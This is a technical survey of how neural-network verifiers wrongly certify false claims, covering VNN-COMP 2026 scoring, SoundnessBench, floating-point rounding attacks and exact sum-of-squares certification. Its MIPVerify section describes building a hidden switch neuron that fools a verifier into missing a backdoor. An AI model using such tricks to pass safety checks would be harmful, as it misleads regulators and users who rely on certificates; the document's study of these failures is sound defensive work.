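The main public record of verifier errors is VNN-COMP, a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools did on the 3,373 instances of the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for no answer.

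The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, any tool that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. The organisers run this input through the network in a fixed software environment. If the output breaks the property, the tools that answered "safe" lose points. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, "safe" counts as correct.

Rounding complicates even this check. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only to within a tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could report a counterexample to it, and both could score. Since 2026, the input has to meet its conditions exactly. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that reported the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that answered "safe". As a result,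 there may be no penalty for either answer when a violation is so slight that it depends on rounding.

| Tool | Answers scored correct | Of these, "safe" | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 1 |
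| N2v | 1,677 | 632 | 0 |
| Act | 1,558 | 799 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false "safe" verdicts and reported violations whose counterexample was missing or failed the check. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. α,β-CROWN got its one penalty on an instance that no tool solved. An unchallenged "safe" would have counted as correct there, so α,β-CROWN must have reported a violation and submitted a counterexample that failed the check.

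NeuralSAT's 94 penalties are harder to interpret. It received 86 of them on a set of sentence classifiers and the other eight on networks for which another tool found a valid counterexample. In those eight cases, NeuralSAT either certified a false claim or submitted a faulty counterexample, and the published tables don't show which.

Vibecheck, which came second with no penalties, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. Its developers built it with the agent in two months.

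The competition can also miss false verdicts. SobolBox tests many inputs, uses optimization to look for worse ones, and reports "safe" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since no finite sample can rule out a violation at every input. The competition still scored 204 of them as correct. SobolBox's only two penalties were on image generators for which other tools found counterexamples. On the same benchmark, it earned credit for nine "safe" verdicts, while no other tool earned credit for more than eight.

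Under the scoring rules, a penalty cancels the points from 15 correct answers, so a tool gains on average by guessing if fewer than one guess in 16 incurs a penalty.

Act certified all 200 instances of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. The next best tool certified 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of the 200, so Act received full marks, and it may have been right every time. But in the 2023 competition, Marabou also certified 100 percent of the vision transformer benchmark, and no participant could find a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how the tool used an external solver.

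### Networks with planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to test verifiers on claims known to be false. They trained small networks to misclassify a few chosen inputs while classifying the surrounding inputs correctly. A verifier is wrong if it certifies that the network correctly labels every input in a region containing one of these chosen inputs, even if no other tool can show the error.

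The planted inputs also had to be hard to find. Many verifiers begin with a quick search for counterexamples, and a verifier that finds one never reaches the code that produces proofs. The researchers therefore kept only the inputs that much stronger searches failed to find, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. That left 206 counterexamples across 26 networks. They also included cases with no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every claim was false.

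These counterexamples occupy very small regions of the input space. In two networks, changing each input value by less than 0.001 was typically enough to restore the correct label, although the claims allowed changes of up to 0.5 for one network and 0.2 for the other.

Three verifiers certified some of the 206 false claims. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each have two ways of splitting a problem into cases, and each certified 10 false claims with the worse of the two. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou certified none, but neither could handle the vision transformers, which contained 20 of the counterexamples.

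All of the errors by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT were on two networks with average pooling. An average pooling layer averages the values in a small window, moves the window along and repeats. Both verifiers compute their bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, whose formula for these layers was correct only when the window moved by exactly its own width. When it moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without warning. Exact arithmetic would not have prevented the errors, because the formula was wrong for these networks. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases, and the fix was added to both verifiers.

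This case also gives us less reason to trust a verdict that several tools agree on. Two verifiers from different research groups certified the same false claims because they shared a library.

Marabou's errors occurred on one network with tanh units and on both vision transformers. Its developers suspected a bug in how it interacts with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine, but the exact cause remained unknown.

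Passing SoundnessBench without a false certification is only modest evidence that a verifier is sound. The benchmark's networks are hard to verify, and a tool that rarely returns "safe" has few chances to return it wrongly. In the cases without planted counterexamples, PyRAT certified 25 percent of the claims about networks with one convolutional layer and 12.5 percent of those about networks with two.

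VNN-COMP 2026 included a 60-instance version of the benchmark. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 45 instances, and five tools certified the same 14 others. Verifiers missed most of the planted counterexamples in the original tests, so the best tools may have become much better at finding them, although the networks were different.

### Why these counts give no error rate

Dividing the number of penalties by the number of answers doesn't give an error rate, because the penalties include failed counterexamples and leave out every false "safe" verdict that nobody exposed. Those missing errors are probably concentrated in the hardest instances, where only one tool has an answer and the others can't check it.

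The mix of instances is also arbitrary from a user's point of view. Participants vote on which benchmarks go in the main track, choose which ones to enter, and tune their tools for them. The sentence classifiers make up almost a third of the main track, so a bug that affects them counts for far more than one that affects the 12 instances on certificates for control systems.

Verifier errors also come in clusters. With its worse setting, α,β-CROWN certified every planted false claim about two of the SoundnessBench networks and none about the other 24. Its average of about 5 percent is a poor guide to any particular network, because the risk was very high for networks with the unusual pooling layers and apparently low for the rest. As a more direct remedy, Ladner and colleagues propose the long-term goal of requiring tools to submit a proof with each "safe" verdict.

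### A neuron that rounds to zero

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that rounding alone can lead a verifier to certify a false claim. They tested MIPVerify, which turns a ReLU network into a mixed-integer problem and passes it to a solver. This method is complete in theory.

Their simplest network sorts numbers between 0 and 1 into two classes. The result depends on a neuron whose largest value is ω + 1 − ω, where ω is an enormous weight. The exact value is 1, and the network also gets 1 when it runs, because it adds the 1 after the two copies of ω have cancelled. But the solver can add the terms in a different order. If it computes ω + 1 first, the result rounds to ω, just as 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, and subtracting ω leaves 0. The neuron then appears never to switch on, and one of the two classes appears unreachable.

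The researchers tried 500 random values for the slope of another neuron and 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. For each of the 8,500 combinations, they checked whether any allowed input changes the network's answer. At least one always does, but MIPVerify reported every time that none does, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or the open-source solver GLPK.

They then used such a neuron as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. When a certain pattern appears in the image, the switch turns on and the network gives a different label. MIPVerify reported that small changes to the image could cause errors for 4.38 percent of the test images, the same as for the original network, but the true figure was 100 percent.

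The certifier can defend against this trick by changing every weight at random, by up to one part in a billion, before verifying the network. The two copies of ω then no longer cancel, and what remains is usually far larger than 1. About half the time the remainder is negative and the switch can never turn on. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it. In one such digit classifier, MIPVerify found the problem for 98.3 percent of the test images. The same random changes didn't affect the original network's accuracy or verification results. Zombori and colleagues still expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

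### Ordinary networks and borderline images

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found false certifications by MIPVerify without altering the network. They trained two image classifiers in a standard way, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and one on CIFAR10's small colour photographs. For each dataset, they took 32 images for which MIPVerify certified that no small change to the image could alter the label.

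They then dimmed each image until MIPVerify's verdict was about to change. At this brightness, the worst allowed change leaves the correct class barely ahead of the closest other class, so the margin can be smaller than the rounding error in the network's output. Finally, they searched near that worst case for an image that the running network misclassifies.

They repeated the search for five implementations of the network's convolutional layers, because different programs round differently. All five came with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. The table gives the number of successes out of 32.

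| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster but rounds less accurately, was the easiest to exploit. In 18 cases the final search was unnecessary because the network already misclassified the near-worst image that MIPVerify had supplied. Many attempts failed because the verifier ran out of time before it located the boundary precisely.

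The 26 percent success rate applies only to images deliberately placed on the boundary. Unlike the false claims reported by Zombori and colleagues, which were false even in exact arithmetic, these claims may be true of the ideal network but false of the program that runs.

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that computes looser bounds. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. The looser bounds protected against false certification because CROWN could only certify claims that held by some margin. This protection failed when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights as well as its input. They built a network that CROWN wrongly certified and found misclassified inputs for all five implementations.

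### A sensitivity bound of zero

Some certifiers avoid a search by using a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Suppose the gap between the scores of two classes changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. If the top class leads by more than εL, no input change of size ε can put the other class ahead.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that floating-point rounding could make an earlier certifier of this type, by Klas Leino and colleagues, compute L = 0 for networks with very small weights. A bound of zero means that the gap between the scores doesn't depend on the input. Any lead is then greater than εL, so the certifier approves the output for input changes of any size.

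Very small numbers can round to zero. For example, single precision has no positive numbers below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the square of 10⁻²³ becomes 0. The Euclidean norm of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a program that computes it directly can get 0 for a list with no zeros in it. A certifier that uses the norm as an upper bound has to round it up, because an underestimate can make it approve something false.

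Tobler and colleagues reported two ordinary programming errors in the same certifier to its developers. One produced misleadingly small Lipschitz constants. When the researchers altered a digit classifier to trigger this error, the certifier approved nearly all of its 10,000 test outputs, and they found counterexamples for 8,682 of them. The other error made the certifier approve any output in which all classes had equal scores, although the slightest change could break the tie.

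The mathematical method was also flawed. The certifier used power iteration to estimate the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. This technique repeatedly applies the layer to a trial input and measures the stretch. No trial input can be stretched by more than the maximum, so in exact arithmetic the estimate approaches the true value from below, but a safe bound must be at or above it. Tobler and colleagues later wrote a replacement that uses exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of its code.

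### What has changed since 2021

The experiments on MIPVerify are old, and the leading tools now work differently. The best performers in 2026 compute bounds layer by layer on graphics cards and split the problem into cases when necessary. α,β-CROWN, a successor to CROWN, uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. MIPVerify did not take part in the 2026 competition, and it is unclear whether it would still make the same mistakes.

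Most newer tools still round, however. α,β-CROWN computes in single or double precision. PyRAT's developers say that it accounts for floating-point error on ordinary processors, but they don't say the same for graphics cards, which it also uses for larger networks. The repair to auto_LiRPA removed one programming error but did not make its arithmetic rigorous.

### Do contrived failures matter?

These rounding failures arguably need either absurdly large weights or carefully chosen inputs. A weight of 2⁵⁴ is about 18 million billion, and no normal training process would produce one. Changing the original digit classifier's weights by one part in a billion did not change its verification results, which suggests that the results didn't depend on rounding. In Jia and Rinard's experiment, the dimmed images were within about 10⁻⁷ of the brightness at which the verdict flipped.

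This argument works well for a developer who trained the network and wants to certify a claim that holds by a wide margin. Programming errors such as the one in auto_LiRPA are probably a greater danger there. But numerical problems have also appeared without an attacker. Jia and Rinard point to earlier reports that MIPVerify and another verifier, Reluplex, occasionally gave incorrect results on large benchmarks, and that MIPVerify sometimes returned "not a number" for networks with some of their connections removed. Borderline cases can also arise in normal use. If an engineer uses a verifier to find the largest disturbance that a network can tolerate, the search approaches the point where the claim becomes false.

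A regulator or customer may have to decide whether to accept a network from a supplier who wants it to pass. The supplier can choose the weights and needs only one mistake in the verifier, so it doesn't matter how rarely ordinary training produces weights that trigger such mistakes. Inspecting the network for enormous weights is not enough either, since Zombori and colleagues showed that a network can fool a verifier without any single weight standing out.

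A safety margin protects against false certificates only if someone has proved a bound on the verifier's error for that particular network. With a margin, a certifier could verify a network for disturbances of up to 0.1 and then claim only that it tolerates 0.09999. Jia and Rinard point out that nothing guarantees the verifier's error is smaller than this margin, and a supplier can also design a network that magnifies small errors. In the network that Zombori and colleagues built, a neuron's computed value was 0 when it should have been 1, which was enough to hide an entire class.

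## How is a floating-point answer turned into an exact proof?

When an exact certificate exists, a solver's floating-point answer is often close to one. The usual approach is therefore to correct the solver's answer in exact arithmetic and then check the result with an exact test. If it passes, the claim is true regardless of any errors the solver made. If it fails, the claim remains unproven.

Solving a semidefinite program exactly from the start is rarely practical. The exact solution usually consists of algebraic numbers, which are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, and the degree of those polynomials can be enormous. In *Computing sum of squares decompositions with rational coefficients*, Peyrl and Parrilo (2008) cite a class of problems with 20 × 20 matrices where the degree is about 1.67 × 10⁴¹. Such a solution is too large to write down exactly, but a solver can approximate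 it to any number of digits.

### Solve, round, project, test

For a polynomial f with rational coefficients, Peyrl and Parrilo look for a Gram matrix of fractions in four steps:

1. Solve the semidefinite program in floating point to get an approximate Gram matrix.
2. Round each entry to a nearby fraction.
3. Project the rounded matrix onto the exact coefficient equations. For each monomial, add up the entries that contribute to it, compare the total with the coefficient in f, and spread the error evenly over those entries.
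4. Test in exact arithmetic whether the resulting matrix is positive semidefinite.

Take f = x⁴ − x² + 1. With the monomials 1, x and x², the coefficients of f determine everything in the Gram matrix except one number a, and its rows are

(1, 0, −a), (0, 2a − 1, 0) and (−a, 0, 1).

This matrix is positive semidefinite whenever a lies between 1/2 and 1. Suppose the solver returns −0.7500003 in the corners and 0.4999998 in the middle. The obvious fractions are −3/4 and 1/2. They give an x² coefficient of 2 × (−3/4) + 1/2 = −1, which is already correct, so the projection changes nothing. The proof is

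x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − 3/4)² + x²/2 + 7/16.

Cruder rounding shows what the projection does. To one decimal place, the entries are −0.8 and 0.5, and the x² coefficient comes out as −1.1. Three entries contribute to it, the two corners and the middle, so step 3 adds 1/30 to each. The corners become −23/30 and the middle 8/15, which leads to

x⁴ − x² + 1 = (x² − 23/30)² + (8/15)x² + 371/900.

This is an equally valid proof.

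The exact test in step 4 completes the square, one monomial at a time. It uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, so if the matrix entries are fractions, the coefficients of the squares are too. The matrix is positive semidefinite if no square has a negative coefficient. For the false claim from earlier, that x² − 2x + 1 − 10⁻⁹ is never negative, the coefficients are 1 and −10⁻⁹, so the test rejects the matrix.

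Peyrl and Parrilo also applied the method to lower bounds. Earlier researchers had computed −2.11291382 as a numerical lower bound for x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ − 4xyz + x + y + z. The exact method gave a proven bound of −35448817/16777216, or about −2.11291415, which is weaker by only 3 × 10⁻⁷.

### How much rounding the margin allows

Whether the method succeeds depends on three distances. Let ε be the smallest eigenvalue of the solver's matrix, which is its margin. Let δ be the distance from that matrix to the nearest one that reproduces f exactly, and let τ be the distance that rounding moves it. (The distance between two matrices is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.) Peyrl and Parrilo proved that the final matrix is positive semidefinite if

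τ² + δ² ≤ ε².

Projecting the solver's matrix onto the set of matrices that reproduce f moves it a distance δ, at right angles to that set. Rounding the matrix before projecting it shifts the projected point by at most τ within the set. By Pythagoras' theorem, the final matrix is at most √(τ² + δ²) away from the solver's. Moving a symmetric matrix by some distance changes each eigenvalue by at most that distance, so the final matrix's smallest eigenvalue is at least ε − √(τ² + δ²).

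In the example, ε is about 1/4 and δ about 5 × 10⁻⁷, so any rounding that moves the matrix by less than about 0.25 is safe. Rounding to one decimal place moved it by 0.07. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so its main use is to show how many digits to keep.

If δ is as large as ε, the condition can't guarantee success, however finely we round. One remedy is to write the matrix in terms of its free parameters, as with a above, and round only those. Every value of a reproduces f exactly, so δ is then zero.

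### Claims with no margin

Now let f = (x² − 1)² = x⁴ − 2x² + 1. The Gram matrix has the same shape, but its middle entry is 2a − 2. That entry is nonnegative only if a ≥ 1, while the corner entries require a ≤ 1, so the only valid matrix has a = 1, with eigenvalues 0, 0 and 2. Any error in a, however small, therefore makes the certificate invalid. At a = 0.9999999 the middle entry is −2 × 10⁻⁷, and at a = 1.0000001 the corner entries produce an eigenvalue of −10⁻⁷.

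Coarse rounding would fix this example, because it turns 0.9999999 into 1. It also worked for Cifuentes and colleagues, who looked for the best sum-of-squares lower bound on a version of the Motzkin polynomial, x⁴ + x² + z⁶ − 3x²z². They rounded to 12 binary digits and got −729/4096, whose denominator is 2¹². Coarse rounding depends on the exact answer being a simple fraction.

The lack of margin comes from the zeros of f. If f is zero at a point p and m(p) is the list of monomials evaluated there, then m(p)ᵀQm(p) = 0. If Q is positive semidefinite, then Qm(p) = 0, so Q has a zero eigenvalue. The zeros of (x² − 1)² at 1 and −1 account for both zero eigenvalues in the example.

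This happens in many practical problems. Subtracting a polynomial's exact minimum leaves a polynomial that is zero at the minimizer, so searching for the best possible bound leads to such cases. A Lyapunov function is also zero at the resting point by definition.

If we know where f is zero, we can restrict the sum to squares of polynomials that are also zero there, because a sum of squares is zero only where every square is zero. The only linear combinations of 1, x and x² that vanish at both 1 and −1 are multiples of x² − 1. Replacing the three monomials with that one polynomial shrinks the Gram matrix to the single entry 1, which is far enough from zero to tolerate rounding error. A Lyapunov function is zero at the origin, so we can leave out the constant monomial. Mathematicians call this facial reduction, because the positive semidefinite matrices that send a given set of vectors to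 zero form a face of the set of all positive semidefinite matrices. *Facial reduction for exact polynomial sum of squares decompositions* (2018) extends Peyrl and Parrilo's method in this way.

### Recovering the face from the numerical answer

When nobody knows the zeros in advance, the solver's answer may reveal them. *Optimality of spherical codes via exact semidefinite programming bounds* (Cohn, de Laat and Leijenhorst, 2024) uses this idea to prove that certain arrangements of points on a sphere are as spread out as possible, meaning that the smallest distance between points can't be increased. The proof needs a bound exactly equal to the number of points, so a slightly weaker one isn't enough. Projecting the solver's answer onto the constraints often failed because eigenvalues that should have been zero could turn negative.

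They first solved each problem to at least 40 digits. They then collected the vectors that the solver's matrix sends almost to zero, made them the rows of another matrix, and row-reduced it. A matrix has only one fully reduced form, so if the exact vectors have a rational description, each entry of the reduced form is close to a particular fraction, which can replace it. A change of coordinates then removed these directions and left a smaller matrix with only positive eigenvalues, which could be rounded and corrected. The final check would reveal any wrongly guessed fraction.

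An earlier version of the technique took 8 hours to round its largest problem, and the new one took 30 seconds. The change of coordinates helped keep the problems small. In one application, the older approach of adding an equation for every zero direction would have raised the number of constraints from 710 to 10,835.

The size of the proof depends heavily on how the last correction is made. In one set of problems, moving to the closest exact solution produced proofs of about 11 gigabytes each. Cohn and colleagues instead corrected only randomly selected matrix entries, which made the proofs about 500 times smaller. Correcting too few entries could change the matrix enough to make positive eigenvalues negative, so they corrected about 10 percent more entries than the minimum.

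The table shows the time that each stage took for four of their problems.

| Points and dimension | Digits | Solve | Round | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 in 20 dimensions | 40 | 9 s | 0.2 s | 0.1 s |
| 288 in 16 dimensions | 40 | 205 s | 4 s | 2 s |
| 1,050,624 in 1,024 dimensions | 100 | 61 hours | 1.7 hours | 52 minutes |
| 8 in 3 dimensions | 60 | 112 s | 210 s | 100 s |

In the first three problems, rounding and checking together took less than 5 percent as long as solving. Exactness adds more time than these figures show, because solving to 40 or 100 digits is much slower than solving in double precision. The last problem involves √2, so fractions alone were not enough, and rounding took longer than solving.

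The method doesn't always work. For 24 points on an ordinary sphere, the numerical bound appears to be exact, but Cohn and colleagues could not turn it into a proof. The certificate seems to need roots of cubic equations, and finding the zero directions would take more precision than they could achieve.

### Reserving a margin before solving

A safety proof rarely needs the best possible bound. If a vehicle must stay at least 1 metre from a wall and its true minimum distance is 1.2 metres, proving a minimum of 1.1 metres is enough. Settling for a weaker bound can create the margin needed for rounding.

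Polak (2026) did this in *Sum-of-squares certificates for symmetric polynomials on the hypercube* to refute a conjecture by Etienne de Klerk and Monique Laurent. They had proposed that 1/80, or 0.0125, is the smallest constant C for which x₁x₂⋯x₈ + C has a certificate of degree 8 on the cube where every variable lies between 0 and 1. Numerically, the smallest constant was about 0.0107. Polak fixed C at 0.011 and had the solver make the smallest eigenvalue as large as possible.

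The margin was still only about 10⁻¹², so an answer with errors of 10⁻⁸ would have been useless, and Polak started from a high-precision one. After rounding it, Polak adjusted 155 matrix entries to satisfy 67 equations exactly. Polak then confirmed that the matrices were positive semidefinite by computing all their principal minors, which are the determinants of the submatrices left after deleting some rows and the matching columns. The largest matrix had 13 rows and 8,191 principal minors. This number roughly doubles with each extra row, so completing the square is a better test for large matrices.

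Exact certificates can also prove that something does not exist, which is the form most safety claims take. Glazyrin and Nozaki (2026), in *Almost tight spherical 2e-designs*, used semidefinite programming to show that no set of 11 points on a sphere gives the correct average for every polynomial of degree up to 4. Together with other nonexistence results, this showed that the smallest such set has 12 points.

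Another way to reserve a margin is to subtract a small positive polynomial from f before solving, as in *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar's Representations* (2018). The solver finds squares for what remains, and the reserve absorbs the errors. Suppose the rounded squares leave an error of 10⁻⁶x³. Since

x³ = ½(x + x²)² − ½(x² + x⁴),

that error is a square minus ½ × 10⁻⁶ each of x² and x⁴. The proof is complete if the reserve contains at least that much of both.

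*Dual certificates and efficient rational sum-of-squares decompositions for polynomial optimization* (Davis and Papp, 2021) uses a vector from the dual problem as the certificate. An exact formula converts this vector into a Gram matrix that always reproduces the polynomial f, so no projection is needed. The floating-point numbers in the vector don't need rounding either, because each is already a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. If f has some margin, a region of vectors gives positive semidefinite matrices, so small errors in the vector are harmless.

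### Repairing the answer afterwards

In November 2026, Henrion and colleagues published a method that repairs a certificate after solving. It needs no margin in the solver's matrix, but the resulting bound is slightly weaker.

Their simplest example is the claim that x ≥ −1 for every x between −1 and 1. An exact certificate is

x + 1 = ½(1 + x)² + ½(1 − x²),

where both terms on the right are nonnegative on the interval. Suppose rounding turns the second ½ into 0.4999. To keep the equation true, the first term must become 0.5001 + x + 0.4999x². This polynomial is not a sum of squares, because it dips to about −2 × 10⁻⁸ near x = −1.0002.

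The repair multiplies the identity 1 = ½(1 + x²) + ½(1 − x²) by 2 × 10⁻⁸ and adds it to the faulty certificate. The first term, 10⁻⁸(1 + x²), raises the faulty polynomial just enough to make it a sum of squares, and the second increases the multiplier of 1 − x² by 10⁻⁸. The result is an exact proof that x + 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁸ is nonnegative on the interval, so x ≥ −1.00000002 there.

The general method works in the same way:

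1. Factor each numerical Gram matrix as a matrix times its own transpose and round the factor. The product is then positive semidefinite whatever the rounding did.
2. Compute the remaining error in the coefficients exactly.
3. Add a constant large enough to cover the error, using an identity like the one above.
4. Adjust the unknowns, for example by lowering the bound, to pay for the constant.

For a ball, a constant of r + 1 times the size of the error is enough, where r is the highest degree of the monomials. For a box, the factor is the number of monomials, which grows quickly with the number of variables.

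One of their tests concerns a system that follows ẋ = x + 5/9 from x = 0 for one unit of time. The goal is a lower bound on 2tx − x² + 1/5 along the path, where the true minimum of this quantity is 0.2. The solver CSDP returned two estimates, 0.1999999984 and 0.2000000048, and the second is too high to be a valid lower bound. The repaired certificate proved a bound of 0.199997498. A sharper version, which tests the whole repaired matrix instead of estimating the error separately, lost only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Either bound would be enough if safety required the quantity to stay above 0.1.

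The type of certificate can loosen a bound much more than the repair does. In another test, Henrion and colleagues bounded the fraction of an interval that a smaller interval occupies. The true value is 0.25, and the solver's bound was 0.38595, which is 54 percent too high. The repair raised it only to 0.38597.

They also compared the repair with a simplified version of the method that reserves a polynomial before solving. The table shows how much of each bound was lost on three published problems.

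| Numerical bound | Basic repair | Sharper repair | Reserve before solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| −40.3276 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3645.3551 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

The reserve method also had to solve each problem again, and it needed three attempts on the last one. This is only weak evidence against it, because the simplified version, unlike the full algorithm, did not raise the precision when an attempt failed.

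The repair works only if the region is bounded and described in the right form. For the interval from −1 to 1, the description 1 − x² ≥ 0 works, but the equivalent pair 1 − x ≥ 0 and 1 + x ≥ 0 does not. The repair can also fail for a system that runs indefinitely. If a certificate requires some function to increase along every path, adding a constant to its rate of increase may be impossible, because the rate is always zero at a resting point. The test above avoided this problem because its function could depend on time, so a small multiple of t supplied the extra increase.

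### Linear and mixed-integer programs

For a linear program with rational data, software can usually turn the floating-point answer into an exact rational one. It uses the floating-point answer to identify which constraints hold with equality and which multipliers are nonzero, solves the corresponding equations in fractions, and checks the remaining inequalities exactly.

In the earlier example, the unsafe states satisfy 3x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.34. The stored multiplier was slightly less than 1/3, so the x terms didn't cancel. But the solver had correctly identified both multipliers, y₁ and y₂, as positive. For the x terms to cancel, they must satisfy 3y₁ − y₂ = 0, and setting y₂ = 1 gives y₁ = 1/3 exactly. The combined inequality is again 0 ≤ −1/150, which is false, so the proof is complete. This approach works even for a bound with no margin, because fixing some multipliers at exactly zero has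 the same effect as recovering the face. If the solver picked the wrong set of multipliers, the exact check detects the mistake, and the search can continue from there in exact arithmetic.

Solving large systems of equations in fractions is slow. Iterative refinement reduces the work by using a floating-point solver repeatedly. Suppose a solver that keeps three digits solves 3y = 1 and returns 0.333. The exact residual is 1 − 3 × 0.333 = 0.001. Multiplying the residual by 1,000 gives the right-hand side of a new problem, 3d = 1, for which the solver again returns 0.333. Dividing this by 1,000 and adding it to the first answer gives 0.333333. Each round adds about three correct digits, even though the solver keeps only three at a time.

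If the exact answer is a fraction with denominator at most q, enough correct digits identify it. Two different fractions with denominators up to q differ by at least 1/q², so at most one lies within 1/(2q²) of the computed value. For q = 1,000 and a computed value of 0.333333, that fraction is 1/3. Continued fractions find it quickly, and Peyrl and Parrilo also use them to round Gram matrices.

A mixed-integer solver also searches a tree of cases. It can use floating point to choose where to split a case, but it has to be exact when it simplifies the problem, closes a case or accepts a solution. Cook and colleagues built a version of SCIP this way, and it chose among several rigorous methods for bounding each case. Some of these methods replace exact fractions with controlled rounding, which the next section covers.

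The roughly tenfold slowdown of SCIP 10.0's exact mode, mentioned earlier, is the best guide to how much longer exact solving currently takes. The exact mode can write a log of its steps for a separate program to check. It covers only linear mixed-integer problems, so it can't directly handle the polynomial conditions of most barrier certificates.

Exact solving would have prevented Zombori and colleagues from fooling MIPVerify, because the order of additions doesn't affect the result in exact arithmetic. The program that translates the network into constraints must also be exact. If it rounds a neuron's upper bound down, the constraints can exclude some of the network's actual behavior, and a proof that is correct for those constraints may not hold for the network.

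### True claims with no rational certificate

Some polynomials with rational coefficients are sums of squares, but only if the squares have irrational coefficients. In 2008, Peyrl and Parrilo wrote that, as far as they knew, the existence of such polynomials was an open question. Mathematicians have since found examples. *Sum of squares decomposition of positive polynomials with rational coefficients* (2023) gives a polynomial of degree 4 in four variables that is a sum of three squares with coefficients involving the cube root of 2, but is not a sum of squares with rational coefficients. The proof shows that every polynomial squared in such a sum must be a combination of six fixed polynomials, and that no nonzero combination of those six has only rational coefficients.

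Square roots of positive numbers don't cause this problem. Suppose f = Σ(aᵢ + bᵢ√2)², where f and all the aᵢ and bᵢ have rational coefficients. Expanding the squares gives

f = Σ(aᵢ² + 2bᵢ²) + 2√2 Σaᵢbᵢ.

Because f is rational, the last sum must be zero, which leaves a rational certificate. The argument is equivalent to averaging the certificate with a copy in which −√2 replaces √2. It fails for the cube root of 2, because the other two cube roots are complex numbers, whose squares need not be nonnegative.

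Rational certificates are guaranteed to exist in two cases. Every nonnegative polynomial in one variable with rational coefficients has one, and five squares are enough. Davis and Papp give a new proof that, in any number of variables, a rational certificate exists whenever f has a Gram matrix with only positive eigenvalues. The exceptions therefore have no such Gram matrix, and Peyrl and Parrilo's method would fail on them however many digits it used.

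Safey El Din and Zhi, in *Computing rational points in convex semi-algebraic sets and SOS decompositions*, give a procedure that decides whether a rational certificate exists. Its running time can grow exponentially with the cube of the number of free parameters in the Gram matrix, so it is practical only for very small problems. A more practical option is to store the cube root of 2 as a symbol whose cube is 2 and calculate with it exactly. An engineer who can accept a slightly weaker claim can also add a small positive polynomial to f to create a margin.

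A true claim may have no sum-of-squares certificate. The version of the Motzkin polynomial above has a true minimum of 0, so the exact bound of −729/4096, or about −0.18, is correct but weak. Computing with more digits can't improve it, because no better bound has a certificate of that form. Multiplying the polynomial f by a suitable sum of squares q can help. If qf is also a sum of squares and q is not identically zero, then f is never negative. Cifuentes and colleagues found an exact certificate of this kind for the Motzkin polynomial, and their software confirmed the identity using fractions.

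## Can a proof be rigorous without exact arithmetic?

A proof can be rigorous without exact arithmetic if someone proves how large the rounding error can be. Suppose a program computes 0.25 for a quantity that must be positive, and the total rounding error is provably at most 0.01. The true value is then at least 0.24, which proves the claim even though the program rounded at every step. This method is faster than exact arithmetic because the numbers never get longer, but it requires the claim to hold with some margin.

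### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic accounts for rounding if the program rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With three significant digits, π lies between 3.14 and 3.15, and √2 between 1.41 and 1.42. The product of the lower bounds is 4.4274, which rounds down to 4.42, and the product of the upper bounds is 4.473, which rounds up to 4.48. So π√2 lies between 4.42 and 4.48. Keeping fewer digits would widen the interval, but the true value would still be inside it.

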